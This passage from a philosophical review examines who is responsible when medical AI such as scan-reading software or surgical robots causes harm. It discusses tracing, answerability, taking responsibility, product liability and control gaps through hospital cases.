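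A harder test is a hypothetical case in which nobody has control when the harm occurs. A hospital buys software to read chest scans overnight, when no radiologist is on duty. The developer tells the medical director to test it first on 500 of the hospital's past scans. The director understands why this matters, but he skips the test so that the service can open on time. The software works badly with the hospital's scanner. A month later it reports a collapsed lung as normal, and the patient dies. The doctor on duty is not trained to read the scan, the developer has no access to it, and the director is asleep.

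The clinician claim implies that nobody is responsible, because the doctor on duty had no control over the result. The system claim implies the same, because the software did not respond to the relevant facts. Tracing arguably held, since the director was at least in a position to understand the software's limits, but meaningful control also requires tracking. Both claims therefore excuse the director because of his own failure to make sure that the system worked. On either claim, a hospital could avoid blame by never testing anything. The minimal claim avoids this result, since the director controlled whether the test took place.

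### The drunk driver reply

Defenders of a control requirement can explain why the director is to blame by comparing him to the drunk driver, who is responsible for the crash because he earlier chose to drink. The director could not have corrected the scan result that night, but he is responsible because he decided to skip the test.

This reply fits the usual conditions of responsibility, which do not excuse recklessness or negligence. Lang and colleagues use the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for an act that culpably worsens one's own knowledge, and skipping the test is a clear example. In a doctoral thesis, Porter, who co-wrote the sepsis paper, also responds to the responsibility gap with tracing principles for cases where the control or knowledge condition fails.

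Baum and colleagues give a further reason to look at earlier choices. People hand work to an AI agent so that they do not have to control each thing it does. Holding them responsible only for particular harms they foresaw or controlled would therefore create a responsibility gap "by construction". We should ask instead whether they gave the agent adequate instructions and checked its work as carefully as the risks required.

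The drunk driver reply saves only the minimal claim. It does not save the clinician claim, because the person blamed is the director, not the doctor on duty. It does not save the system claim either, because the director controlled only whether to test the software and never had meaningful control of the software itself. This is easy to miss because philosophers use "tracing" in two ways. Tracing blame means following it back to an earlier choice, whereas the tracing condition requires someone with the right understanding of the system and of their own position.

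A person is to blame for harm caused by an earlier choice only if they could have foreseen it, and it matters how broadly we describe what they could foresee. The director could not have foreseen the death of this particular patient, just as a drunk driver cannot foresee which pedestrian he will hit, but both could foresee a type of harm. If it were enough to foresee that software sometimes makes mistakes, anyone who installed any software could be to blame for all its errors. It is more reasonable to ask whether the director could foresee that the software might misread images from a scanner on which nobody had tested it. He could, because the test was meant to check for this problem.

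It also matters whether the test would have made a difference. If the software misreads one in 50 of the hospital's scans, a test on 500 scans would almost certainly have revealed the problem. But if it fails only on a rare pattern that appears in one scan in 1,000, the chance that a sample of 500 would include at least one such scan is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. In that case, the director would still have been wrong to skip the test, but it would be less clear that he was to blame for the death, because the test would probably have missed the fault.

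Finally, there may be no earlier fault. The deferential radiologist's hospital chose a system that was more accurate than he was, and he had good reason to trust it. If we trace the death back to these choices, we find people who had control but did nothing wrong. A drunk driver could have stayed sober, but Lang and colleagues argue that a hospital has no equivalent option. It can use a black box and lose insight into the reasons for a diagnosis, or refuse to use one and be left with human error and bias. They write that a hospital will be "culpably ignorant of something" whatever it chooses, which is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody is to blame for the system's error. If every option leaves the hospital ignorant of something, its ignorance alone cannot be its fault. Tracing can therefore explain why careless choices are blameworthy, but it does not justify blame when people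 chose carefully and the outcome was bad.

### Is the claim true by definition?

If "meaningful human control" means whatever control responsibility requires, then the claim that responsibility requires it is true by definition. The claim becomes informative only when we describe the control in other terms, as the tracking and tracing conditions are meant to do.

The tracing condition does not fully achieve this, because it refers to responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who understands, or could understand, that others "may have legitimate moral reactions toward them" because of the system's effects. People can understand this only if it is true, so we must decide that someone can appropriately be held to account before we can establish that the condition holds. It would be circular to argue that nobody is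 responsible because nobody had meaningful control, if we denied control because nobody could legitimately be held responsible.

A defender could reply that a hospital can check the condition before any harm occurs, for example by asking the head of imaging whether she expects to answer for missed cases. This would avoid the circularity, but it would leave open whether she must actually expect to answer for them or only be able to see that she should.

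Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sometimes adopt the stricter reading. They argue that a weapon may be outside meaningful control if its commanders, for lack of training, do not see its actions as their own, even if the law clearly makes them responsible. This reading makes the condition substantive, but it has odd results if the condition is necessary for responsibility. Suppose the medical director was so arrogant that it never occurred to him that anyone might blame him for skipping the test. If no one else met the condition, he would escape responsibility because of his arrogance. On the more lenient reading, he is responsible because he could have realised that others might blame him. But almost any competent adult in his job could have realised that, so this part of the condition would rule out very little.

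The definition of tracking does not include blame, so the claim that responsibility requires tracking is not true by definition. The hospital that skipped validation is a counterexample to that claim, because its director is to blame for harm done by a system that did not track the facts.

The minimal claim could also be empty because someone always decides to switch the system on. To give it content, we have to say what makes control *relevant*. One reasonable answer is that a person has relevant control if they could have taken a precaution, had a duty to take it, and could have known that it would reduce the risk. The director had this kind of control, but the doctor on duty did not. If a hospital tested its software thoroughly and the software later developed a fault that no reasonable precaution would have caught, nobody had relevant control over that fault, so the minimal claim rules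 out blaming anyone for it.

Philosophers also have a more basic disagreement about why control matters. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, distinguish two kinds of theory. In the first, a person's capacities, such as what they could control, determine whether it is appropriate to hold them responsible. In the second, which goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 work, our practices of resenting, blaming and praising one another determine who is responsible. Matthias's argument depends on the capacity view. Oimann and Tollon found no authors who both believed in responsibility gaps and based responsibility on our practices.

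Someone who bases responsibility on practices can still accept that it requires control, but only because our practices excuse people who lacked it. If the practices changed, the requirement might change too. A common objection is that small children would not become responsible if most people started blaming them. Defenders of the practice view usually answer that blame must be fitting as well as common. But to explain why blaming a small child would not be fitting, they are likely to mention what the child can understand and control, which brings them close to the capacity view.

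### Why control is not enough for blame

None of this shows that control is *sufficient* for responsibility, although medical writers sometimes suggest that it is. In the review by Hille and colleagues, 22 passages gave attributing responsibility as a purpose of meaningful human control. Some writers repeated the formula that humans should remain "in control of, and thus morally responsible for" decisions, which makes responsibility sound like a consequence of control.

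Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the overnight scan reader understands the software thoroughly and knows that others may hold her to account for it. The hospital has tested the software, and it responds to disease reliably enough to meet the agreed threshold. Both conditions hold, so the system is under meaningful human control. The engineer then discovers that the software misses collapsed lungs in patients with a rare type of implant, and decides not to warn anyone. A doctor on duty, who has no way of knowing about the fault, relies on a normal result for one of these patients, and the patient dies. The engineer's control helps explain why she is to blame, but it does not make the doctor culpable. One person's understanding can be enough to meet the tracing condition, but culpability depends on what each person did, knew and could control.

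Even the engineer's control does not make her culpable unless she also does something wrong. Suppose she had warned every hospital about the implants, and the software had then missed a collapsed lung in a patient without an implant, within the error rate everyone had accepted. She would have had just as much control as before. Lang and colleagues hold that control and knowledge together suffice for moral responsibility. Their view is compatible with her not being culpable if "responsible" means that her conduct is open to moral assessment, since the assessment here would be that she did her job properly.

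## The case that people can be responsible without control

Sometimes a patient dies even though everyone did their job properly. If blame requires fault, the family has nobody to blame. But staff would be treating the family badly if they told them only that. Some philosophers conclude that people can be answerable for harm they could not prevent. Others argue that people can take on a responsibility they would not otherwise have.

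### The lorry driver and the vase

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams was interested in the driver's "agent-regret", the special sorrow of someone whose own action led to a disaster. Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, explains that the case also raises a puzzle about apologies. It seems obvious that people owe apologies only for things they are responsible for. The driver does not seem responsible for the death, because he did nothing wrong, but he surely owes the family an apology. Kiener (2025) made this "Lorry Driver Paradox" the starting point of a book on moral responsibility and AI.

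Kiener's solution in *AI and Responsibility* is to separate answerability from blame. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm. Everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians, so the driver is answerable for the child's death even though he did everything the duty required. Kiener calls this "strict" answerability, a term from law for responsibility that does not depend on fault.

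In a contrasting case of Kiener's, which Giubilini also discusses, you open a door and break a vase standing behind it. You were no more at fault than the driver. But people who open doors have no duty to guard against breaking vases, so Kiener thinks you owe no explanation or apology. A removal worker whose job was to protect the contents of the house might well owe one.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener states that causing a harm and having a duty to guard against it are together sufficient for answerability. This principle is too weak to rule out answerability for the vase, because it leaves open whether someone without such a duty could be answerable for some other reason. Giubilini rules it out by treating the two conditions as necessary as well.

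To show that the driver owes the family something, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. Someone who fails to take their children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver could not save the child, but he can do the next best thing by acknowledging his part, explaining how he was driving and assuring the family that he takes their loss seriously. The analogy is imperfect, because the parent failed to do something and the driver drove exactly as he should have. Kiener replies that there is still a mismatch between the aim of the driver's precautions and what happened. He presents strict answerability as the best explanation of the case but does not claim to have proved it.

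A sceptic might offer the simpler explanation that we want the driver to answer only because we don't yet know whether he was careful. Van de Poel and Sand (2023) take a similar view in *Responsibility beyond control*. If you suddenly slap someone in the middle of a conversation, they may fairly ask why. You might explain that a seizure moved your arm, so you had no control and are not to blame. The question was still fair, because they had reason to suspect that you did have control. On this view, the duty to answer seems to lapse once everyone knows the facts. Kiener thinks the duty remains, because even if the child's parents already knew that the driver had taken every care, they would be entitled to hear it from him.

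### Doctors' professional duties

Drivers must avoid injuring people, but doctors must also look after their patients' health, within reasonable limits. Suppose a friend at a party looks at a mole on your arm and says it seems harmless. If it turns out to be cancer, the friend may feel terrible, but he had no duty to detect it. A dermatologist who says the same thing in her clinic has that duty.

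Giubilini applies Kiener's conditions to a doctor whose software misses a skin cancer. She had a professional duty to protect the patient from this harm, and she contributed to it by deciding to rely on the software. She is therefore answerable, although she had no control over how the software reached its result. She can answer that the software was more accurate than she was, so using it was in the patient's interest. If this is a good answer, nobody should blame or punish her, but she still owed an answer.

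The radiologist who defers to the system also meets both conditions. He has to answer for his own decision to trust the system, and he can explain that decision even though the system is a black box.

It is less clear which duties count. Giubilini describes a doctor who refuses, for moral reasons, to provide a late abortion that would have been illegal anyway. Some people would blame him, but Giubilini holds that he is not answerable, because he had no professional or legal duty to provide it. This fits poorly with Kiener's condition, which does not require the duty to be professional or legal. Anyone who thinks the doctor had a moral duty to help the woman would probably think he owes her an explanation. The disagreement matters less for a missed cancer, since doctors have both a moral and a professional duty to look for it.

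Giubilini concludes only that AI creates no responsibility gap if the responsibility we expect of doctors is answerability. Someone who still sees a gap must think that doctors owe their patients more than the most accurate tool available, for example a guaranteed minimum chance of a correct diagnosis. If meeting that standard took more time and money, the duty would fall on the health system. Giubilini leaves aside systems that decide alone, such as Vara's breast screening software when it closes a case without a radiologist. No doctor chooses to rely on the result then, so the answerable people would have to be those who built, bought or set up the software.

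### Too many people to ask

Kiener's account does extend to those people. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, not for half of it. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's duty to answer, but does not remove it.

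He does exclude people who contributed nothing. If Carol had instead built a faulty backup system that would have caused the same crash but was never used, only Dan would be answerable.

If a tumour is missed, the people answerable might include the radiologist, the engineers, the testers and the managers who bought the system. Kiener concludes that AI creates "responsibility abundance", not a responsibility gap. Abundance is also a problem, because a grieving family cannot question 50 people and picking one would be arbitrary. The family is most likely to pick the radiologist because they know his name, which is a poor reason to make him answer for everyone.

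### Taking responsibility

The problem would be smaller if someone took responsibility. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2012) distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility, and reads the lorry driver's case differently from Kiener. Enoch holds that the driver is not responsible for the death but may have a duty to take responsibility for it, and that doing so would make him responsible.

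People cannot take responsibility for just anything. Enoch points out that he could not make himself responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, however sincerely he tried. People are, however, responsible for their own actions whether they accept it or not. Enoch uses the term "penumbral agency" for what lies between these extremes, such as the actions of one's young children or one's country, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own actions. The results of a radiologist's decision to trust a black box seem to belong in this category.

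Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people can make themselves responsible by saying so, and compares this to promising. If you promise to help a friend move house, you acquire a new duty, and your friend can insist on it or release you from it. People who have suffered harm have a similar interest in someone *owing* them an explanation, because being owed one gives them a say in what happens next. Kiener restricts the power to take responsibility in this way to people involved in developing or using the system. A family might find it insulting if someone with no connection to the case claimed responsibility.

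Nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing in advance to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could make such an agreement, covering whatever autonomous weapons did under her command. Kiener objects that the agreement would achieve nothing, because it would be right to blame the commander if she was at fault and wrong if she was not, whatever she had agreed to. For the same reason, a hospital cannot make a radiologist culpable by having him sign a form that says he accepts the blame.

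In 2022, Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist and that people can fill them by taking responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility*, he argues that many people are already answerable, and that someone who takes responsibility gives the family permission to turn to them in particular. This makes the power to take responsibility more plausible, because it no longer creates responsibility from nothing, but also less important, because it only settles who answers first.

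Van de Poel and Sand discuss taking responsibility for the future, using the example of a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood but has no authority over speed limits or traffic lights. It would be unreasonable for others to say that road safety was her responsibility. But she may take on that responsibility and then acquire the control she needs, perhaps by organising her neighbours or winning a seat on the city council. A radiologist who suspected that her hospital's software was missing a certain kind of tumour could likewise take responsibility for getting someone to investigate.

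On this account, you can take on such a responsibility before you have the control it requires, but Van de Poel and Sand think this is reasonable only if you can reasonably expect to gain that control. You do not have to guarantee success. For example, the director of a bus company must hire qualified drivers and have the buses inspected, but she has not failed in her responsibility if a terrorist attacks one of the buses.

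### Sharing out the gaps

Lang and colleagues propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers take responsibility together for the errors of black-box systems. They start from the principle that people can have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. Doctors normally have duties to prevent mistakes, explain their diagnoses, answer for harm and stop the same mistake from happening again. A black box may make these duties impossible to fulfil, which leaves four gaps:

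| Gap | Duty that nobody may be able to fulfil | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foreseeing when or for whom the system will err, and preventing the harm | Developers |
| Explanatory | Telling patients how or why the system reached its result | Hospitals and their staff |
| Retrospective accountability | Responding to harm that has already happened, for example by compensating the patient | Hospitals and their staff |
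| Corrective | Preventing an error from happening again | Developers |

This division matches the work each group already does, since developers normally fix software faults and clinicians normally talk to patients. Lang and colleagues also think it encourages the right character in each group. Developers who disown their software's errors may become careless, and clinicians who disown them may start to approve the software's recommendations without thinking. In the radiologist's case, he would apologise to the family, the hospital might help with their costs, and the developer would use the error to improve the system.

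Someone could object that this is unfair to the radiologist. He arguably ought to follow the more accurate system, and when he does, he has to bear the burden of its mistakes. Lang and colleagues reply that everyone involved chose to build or use the system knowing it would sometimes make inexplicable errors, and that sharing the burden makes it lighter for each of them. They accept that some unfairness remains. They use Shlomo Cohen's term "forced supererogation" for having to choose between an especially praiseworthy act and one that is wrong but not blameworthy. Ordinarily, a person can decline to do more than duty requires without doing anything wrong.

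Refusing to speak to the family afterwards seems blameworthy. The radiologist could not tell that the system was wrong about the tumour, which may excuse the misdiagnosis, but he can decide whether to speak to them. If he knows that he ought to and refuses, his lack of control over the diagnosis is no excuse. Likewise, we could fairly blame the lorry driver if he dismissed the child's death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him.

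A more serious problem is that taking on a duty does not make it possible to fulfil. If nobody can explain why the system classed the tumour as benign, the explanatory gap remains after the hospital accepts responsibility for it. Van de Poel and Sand's condition helps to distinguish duties that can be fulfilled from those that cannot. A developer can reasonably expect to find some patterns in the system's errors and reduce them by retraining it, and a hospital can pay compensation. But the radiologist cannot reasonably expect to discover how a black box reasons. He can explain why he relied on the system, which is enough for answerability in Kiener's sense, but this does not explain why the system classed the tumour as benign.

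Lang and colleagues also argue for the separate claim that sharing responsibility in this way makes it permissible to use black-box systems.

### When an employer demands it

Lang and colleagues want people to take responsibility voluntarily, but an employer might not give them the choice. Suppose a hospital buys software that reads scans and asks all its radiologists to sign a contract accepting responsibility for the results. One of them thinks the software is poor. Every other hospital nearby uses the same contract, so she signs to keep her job.

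In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, Kiener recognises that if people are free to refuse responsibility, perhaps nobody will take it. If the job depends on accepting it, they choose only once, before they can know what harm they will be responsible for. He therefore thinks it is unfair to make liability to blame or punishment a condition of a job. But he allows employers to require answerability, because it is a much lighter burden and treats the employee as someone to reason with.

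Van de Poel and Sand put more weight on whether the person agrees. If someone assigns you a task beyond your control, such as resolving the conflict in the Middle East, you have at most a "task responsibility", which becomes a moral responsibility only if you voluntarily accept it. The radiologist's signature may not count as voluntary acceptance if she had no realistic alternative.

Kiener compares taking responsibility to promising and consenting, so taking responsibility should probably meet similar conditions. A promise made under threat does not bind, and a patient who does not know what an operation involves has not properly consented to it. Fear of losing a job usually puts less pressure on someone than a threat does, and professionals often accept duties as part of their work. The contract could therefore reasonably commit the radiologist to meeting patients' families and explaining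 how she used the software. It would be much less reasonable to make her pay for errors in software she did not choose and could not inspect.

In their 2026 conference paper *Meaningful Responsibilisation*, Wiliński and Ranisch propose two conditions under which doctors can meaningfully take responsibility for what AI does. The doctor must have the expertise to fulfil the duties involved, and these duties must extend those she already has towards her patients because of her professional role. Wiliński and Ranisch want to prevent hospitals from scapegoating medical staff or assigning responsibility more or less at random.

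The expertise condition would protect the doctor on duty in the overnight scan case. Caring for the patient was part of his role, but he was not trained to read the scan, so he could not meaningfully take responsibility for the software's reading of it. He may still be answerable on Kiener's account, because he relied on a wrong result and had a duty to protect the patient. These verdicts are compatible, because explaining what he did that night requires much less expertise than making sure the software reads scans correctly.

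The radiologist who signed the contract has the expertise and the role. The contract is still unfair if the hospital and the developer take on no responsibility in return, because it then moves the burden onto her instead of sharing it.

### Does blame still depend on control?

A defender of the control requirement could accept nearly all of this. Owing the family an explanation does not make an innocent driver culpable. If the control requirement is about culpability, neither answerability nor taking responsibility refutes it. Kiener himself says people cannot make themselves blameworthy by agreement, and van de Poel and Sand hold that blame requires guidance control.

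The objection is correct about culpability, but anyone who makes it concedes that the control requirement does not cover every kind of responsibility. If Kiener is right, even the minimal claim that nobody is responsible unless someone had some relevant control at some time is false for answerability. Nobody has relevant control over a fault that no reasonable precaution would have caught, but staff who had a duty to protect the patient and contributed to the harm would still be answerable. They control other things, such as whether to use the software at all and whether to answer the family's questions, but they do not control the harm.

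Kiener also replies to the objection that a gap in blame remains. A gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and absent. If people who have been harmed can demand an explanation and an acknowledgement, it is unclear what they would gain from blaming someone who was not at fault. Blame is still appropriate when an inquiry reveals fault, as it would with the medical director who skipped the test. Kiener therefore challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain why we would need blame when an inquiry finds no fault.

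This is a good reply when everyone was careful. It is unfair to punish an innocent person, even if the family wants someone to suffer for what happened. Kiener also suggests that answerability encourages people to take care, but this is less certain. A radiologist who can say after every missed tumour that the system is more accurate than he is may soon give this answer without much thought. An explanation also does not replace lost earnings or pay for further treatment.

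### Compensation without fault

Product liability law shows that someone can owe compensation without being at fault. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), people harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

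A patient must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage such as an injury, and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, as long as the patient shows that it is likely. This should help people harmed by black-box systems, since they do not have to find out exactly what went wrong inside the software.

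Such liability requires a manufacturer to pay compensation, which it cannot avoid just by showing that it was careful. Kiener's strict answerability instead requires a doctor to give an explanation, and she can avoid blame by showing that she was careful. Holding the manufacturer liable is easier to justify than blaming an innocent person, because the company profits from the product, can insure itself against claims, and can pay without anyone concluding that it acted wrongly.

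Control still has some role in the directive. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from something within its control, such as a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A manufacturer can also usually avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

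The directive might not help the family of the deferential radiologist's patient. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A system that was more accurate than the radiologist might meet that standard and still miss this tumour. A claim against the radiologist or the hospital for careless treatment would fall under national law, and the family might lose that too if nobody was careless.

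A public scheme could cover such losses, as New Zealand's accident compensation scheme does for many injuries without anyone having to sue the person who caused them. In *When to fill responsibility gaps*, Da Silva (2024) proposes six conditions for filling a gap, one of which is that there is no other way to achieve the good that responsibility would serve. If the state pays for the family's losses, the radiologist has little reason to accept a financial burden for an error that was not his fault. Only he, however, can explain to them why he trusted the system over his own judgement.

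## The case that the duty to secure control comes first

The medical director who skipped the test of the overnight scan reader is to blame partly because nobody had meaningful control of it. This is awkward for anyone who treats such control as a condition of responsibility. On what Hille and colleagues call a standard view, clinicians are responsible for an outcome only if there was meaningful human control. They conclude from their review of medical writing that clinicians, and presumably others, also have a responsibility to make sure there is such control, and that this responsibility exists before there is any outcome to answer for.

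These views are compatible, because one concerns responsibility for past events and the other a duty about future ones. But a lack of control excuses people on the standard view, whereas on the reversed view someone may have to answer for it. Among the few passages in the review that made clear when control applied, 12 described forward-looking control, eight continuous control and only three backward-looking control.

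### Control duties in robotic surgery

What a surgeon must do to keep control depends on how autonomous the robot is. In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) use a scale from level 0, where the robot has no autonomy, to level 5, where no human supervises it. They set aside levels 4 and 5 as speculative.

At level 0, the robot copies the surgeon's hand movements, scales them down and filters out tremor. Surgeons normally use the da Vinci robot this way, and its design gives them control throughout. At level 1, the robot can act against the surgeon's intentions. For example, it may resist when she moves an instrument towards a forbidden region. She must then be able to override it, and she needs enough time and information to judge whether she should. If the robot has learned where the forbidden regions are, she has to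 check it more often than if she had marked them herself.

At level 2, the surgeon chooses a task, the robot carries it out, and she watches, ready to intervene. ROBODOC mills the thigh bone to make room for a hip implant. Bone is rigid, so its position is fairly easy to measure and predict. STAR, an experimental robot, has stitched the intestine of an anaesthetised pig. Soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon supervising STAR would presumably have to watch more closely. At level 3, the robot devises strategies for the task, and the surgeon selects one and monitors the result.

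In passages that Hille and colleagues quote, Ficuciello and colleagues write that a surgeon might be responsible for damage done by an autonomous robot if she failed to exercise control properly. She can defend herself by showing that she carefully fulfilled her control duties. A milling robot might, for example, drift off course in two operations and damage the bone in both. If one surgeon stopped it as soon as the error became visible while the other was dictating notes, only the second is to blame, although both had the power to stop the robot.

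The defence works only if the duties could have secured control. If the robot cuts faster than anyone can react, the attentive surgeon is still not to blame, but her attention did not protect the patient. We then have to ask who gave her a task that nobody could perform. Ficuciello and colleagues want control duties divided among doctors, other staff, institutions, insurers, engineers and manufacturers according to their competence and professional roles.

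### Checking before relying on a system

A surgeon can discover some of these problems before the operation. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven uses the term "meta-task responsibility" for the duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let you do what you ought to do. According to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, his example is the pilot with the collision avoidance system, who may also have someone else inspect it for her. A surgeon who must not injure her patient should likewise find out beforehand whether she can stop the robot and how quickly it responds. If she could easily have learned that the stop button was too slow, she cannot later use that as an excuse.

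But the surgeon has a duty to check only if she is able to. A trainee whose hospital gives him a robot minutes before an operation may have no chance to check. So even if the duty comes first, the surgeon still needs control over whether she will be able to supervise the robot, which she may have even if she cannot control the robot itself. This fits the minimal claim that nobody is responsible unless someone had some relevant control at some time.

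The duty also needs a limit, or she would have to check the engineers who checked the robot, and then whoever trained them. A reasonable limit is that she may trust other people's work unless she has a reason to doubt it, such as a warning from a colleague or a robot that behaves oddly in a test.

### Responsibility gaps and control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, make the stronger claim that we should worry about control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. By artificial agents they mean both autonomous machines and organisations, such as companies and universities. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human for it.

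An agent has a control gap exactly when its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, much like Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. Today's machines lack this ability, but engineers can build them to behave as if they had it. People can have control gaps too. A drunk driver has one from the moment he sets off, whether or not he hits anyone.

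Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent:

1. Blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did.
2. It is impossible to blame any human being for it.
3. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it.
4. If there is a reason to attribute blame, it is possible to do so.
5. Therefore, if blame is fitting, it is possible to attribute it.
6. Therefore, the first two statements cannot both be true.

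The first two statements define a responsibility gap. The third reflects how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the word "fitting". The argument depends most on the fourth, which they derive from the principle that "reason implies can", citing the philosopher Bart Streumer. This principle holds that you have a reason to do something only if you are able to do it.

The principle is plausible. Nobody has a reason to travel back in time and order the biopsy that the deferential radiologist decided against, however much good it would do. One apparent counterexample is a doctor who seems to have a reason to cure a patient whose disease is incurable. A defender can reply that the doctor only wishes she could cure him, and that she has reason to relieve his symptoms instead.

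The word "possible" raises more problems. In one sense it is always possible to attribute blame, because the radiologist's family can blame him whether or not he deserves it. But people who believe in responsibility gaps mean that nobody *deserves* the blame. To contradict them, the fourth statement must mean that there is reason to blame only if someone deserves it. This is also plausible, but a believer in gaps can then make the weaker claim that blame seems called for, rather than that it is fitting.

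Da Silva defines a responsibility gap roughly as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories allow us to attribute and how much our robust intuitions demand. Theories and intuitions can disagree without contradiction. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that there are other useful definitions and argue only against gaps in responsibility itself. Their argument therefore counts against one definition of a gap, but the cases that trouble people remain.

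It also needs an extra assumption when the artificial agent is an organisation. The second statement is about human beings, but the fifth does not require that a human being bear the blame. If a hospital is a moral agent, as many philosophers think organisations can be, it may deserve blame even though none of its staff do. The first two statements would then both be true. To reach a contradiction, we must add that the artificial agent cannot bear the blame either, which is a safe assumption about software that reads scans.

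### Blameless harm and indirect blame

The incoherence argument does not show which of the two statements is false in a particular case. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think that people who see a gap have usually overlooked one of two possibilities.

The first is that nobody deserves blame. If a sober, careful driver has an accident because the sun is in her eyes, no blame is missing. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect that people see missing blame because they make an "anthropomorphic mistake", which is to imagine a human in the machine's place. Robert Sparrow, for example, argued that a human who had done what an autonomous weapon did would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, who is not blameworthy. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who missed an obvious fracture might deserve blame, but it does not follow that someone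 deserves equal blame when software misses it.

The second possibility is that someone is to blame indirectly. When a young child causes damage, a parent may be at fault for not supervising. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish an artificial agent's operators, who contribute directly to what it does, from its enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, safety officers and managers at an industrial plant fail to put safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The operators have to keep their own sections up to the plant's safety standards, but introducing and checking the missing measures was the enablers' job, so the operators have an excuse and the enablers are to blame. A company that used a machine to do wrong on its behalf would also be to blame, because it set up the machine for that purpose.

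In a harder case, many people each make a mistake too small to deserve blame, and together the mistakes cause a disaster. Anyone who thinks the total blame should match the size of the harm will still see a shortfall. But blame arguably depends on how badly people acted, and small mistakes do not become serious wrongs just because they combine.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise "deflationism", the view that the responsibility gap is a false problem. The label only partly fits Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, who think there is a real and urgent problem but that it concerns control.

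### The duty of moral control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that there is a duty to prevent or close control gaps, because such gaps expose other people to an unacceptable risk. They call this the duty of moral control. Like van den Hoven's duty to check, it is a second-order duty, here to make sure that an agent can meet its other obligations. Enablers who neglect it are directly to blame for the control gap, even if no one has come to harm. If the gap later leads to an accident, they are indirectly to blame for that too. Operators may have an excuse, for example if bad management put them under so much pressure that they made mistakes.

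The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out in reply to *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2024). Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke took Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account to imply that a machine is acceptable as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than humans.

However, they tie control gaps too closely to fault. They write that a control gap in an artificial agent must result from a failure by its enablers, and that a blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk. Imagine that a new virus damages the lungs in a way nobody has seen before, and a hospital's scan reader reports infected patients as healthy. The risk is unacceptable from the first day, but nobody could have known about it. Nobody is to blame for this control gap, at least until the hospital should have noticed it. The duty is more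 defensible if it requires people to take reasonable steps to prevent, find and close control gaps.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways of fulfilling the duty:

- **Moral agency:** People can make the artificial agent able to respond to moral reasons itself. This is more realistic for organisations than for machines. A hospital might, for instance, give a committee the power to withdraw software when staff report that it is harming patients.
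- **Meaningful human control:** Designers can make sure that operators understand a partly autonomous machine and can correct it.
- **Safety engineering:** Engineers can add barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage. A scan reader could reject images from unfamiliar scanners, and a radiologist could recheck its results the next morning.
- **Social control:** Regulators and professions can restrict where and how people use the machine, for example by allowing the software to report only scans that are clearly normal.

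The first two options increase the agent's control, or its ability to imitate control. The other two reduce the risk, so that less control is needed. Meaningful human control is only one of the four, so the duty of moral control differs from the duty that Hille and colleagues describe, which is specifically to ensure meaningful human control. A hospital that relied on barriers and restrictions might fulfil the duty of moral control without ensuring meaningful human control.

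In earlier work, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argued that indirect blame can go to designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. It may still be hard to find out which of them deserves it. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap into an "epistemic responsibility gap", which is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a "control misalignment", which is a fault in how control is distributed.

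The revision is useful because the two problems need different remedies. If a hospital cannot tell whether a fatal error came from the software or from a doctor who changed its settings, better records would help. If only the developer can change the settings, and nobody there answers the phone at night, perfect records would show what went wrong but would not help the next patient.

### Dividing the duties for one hospital system

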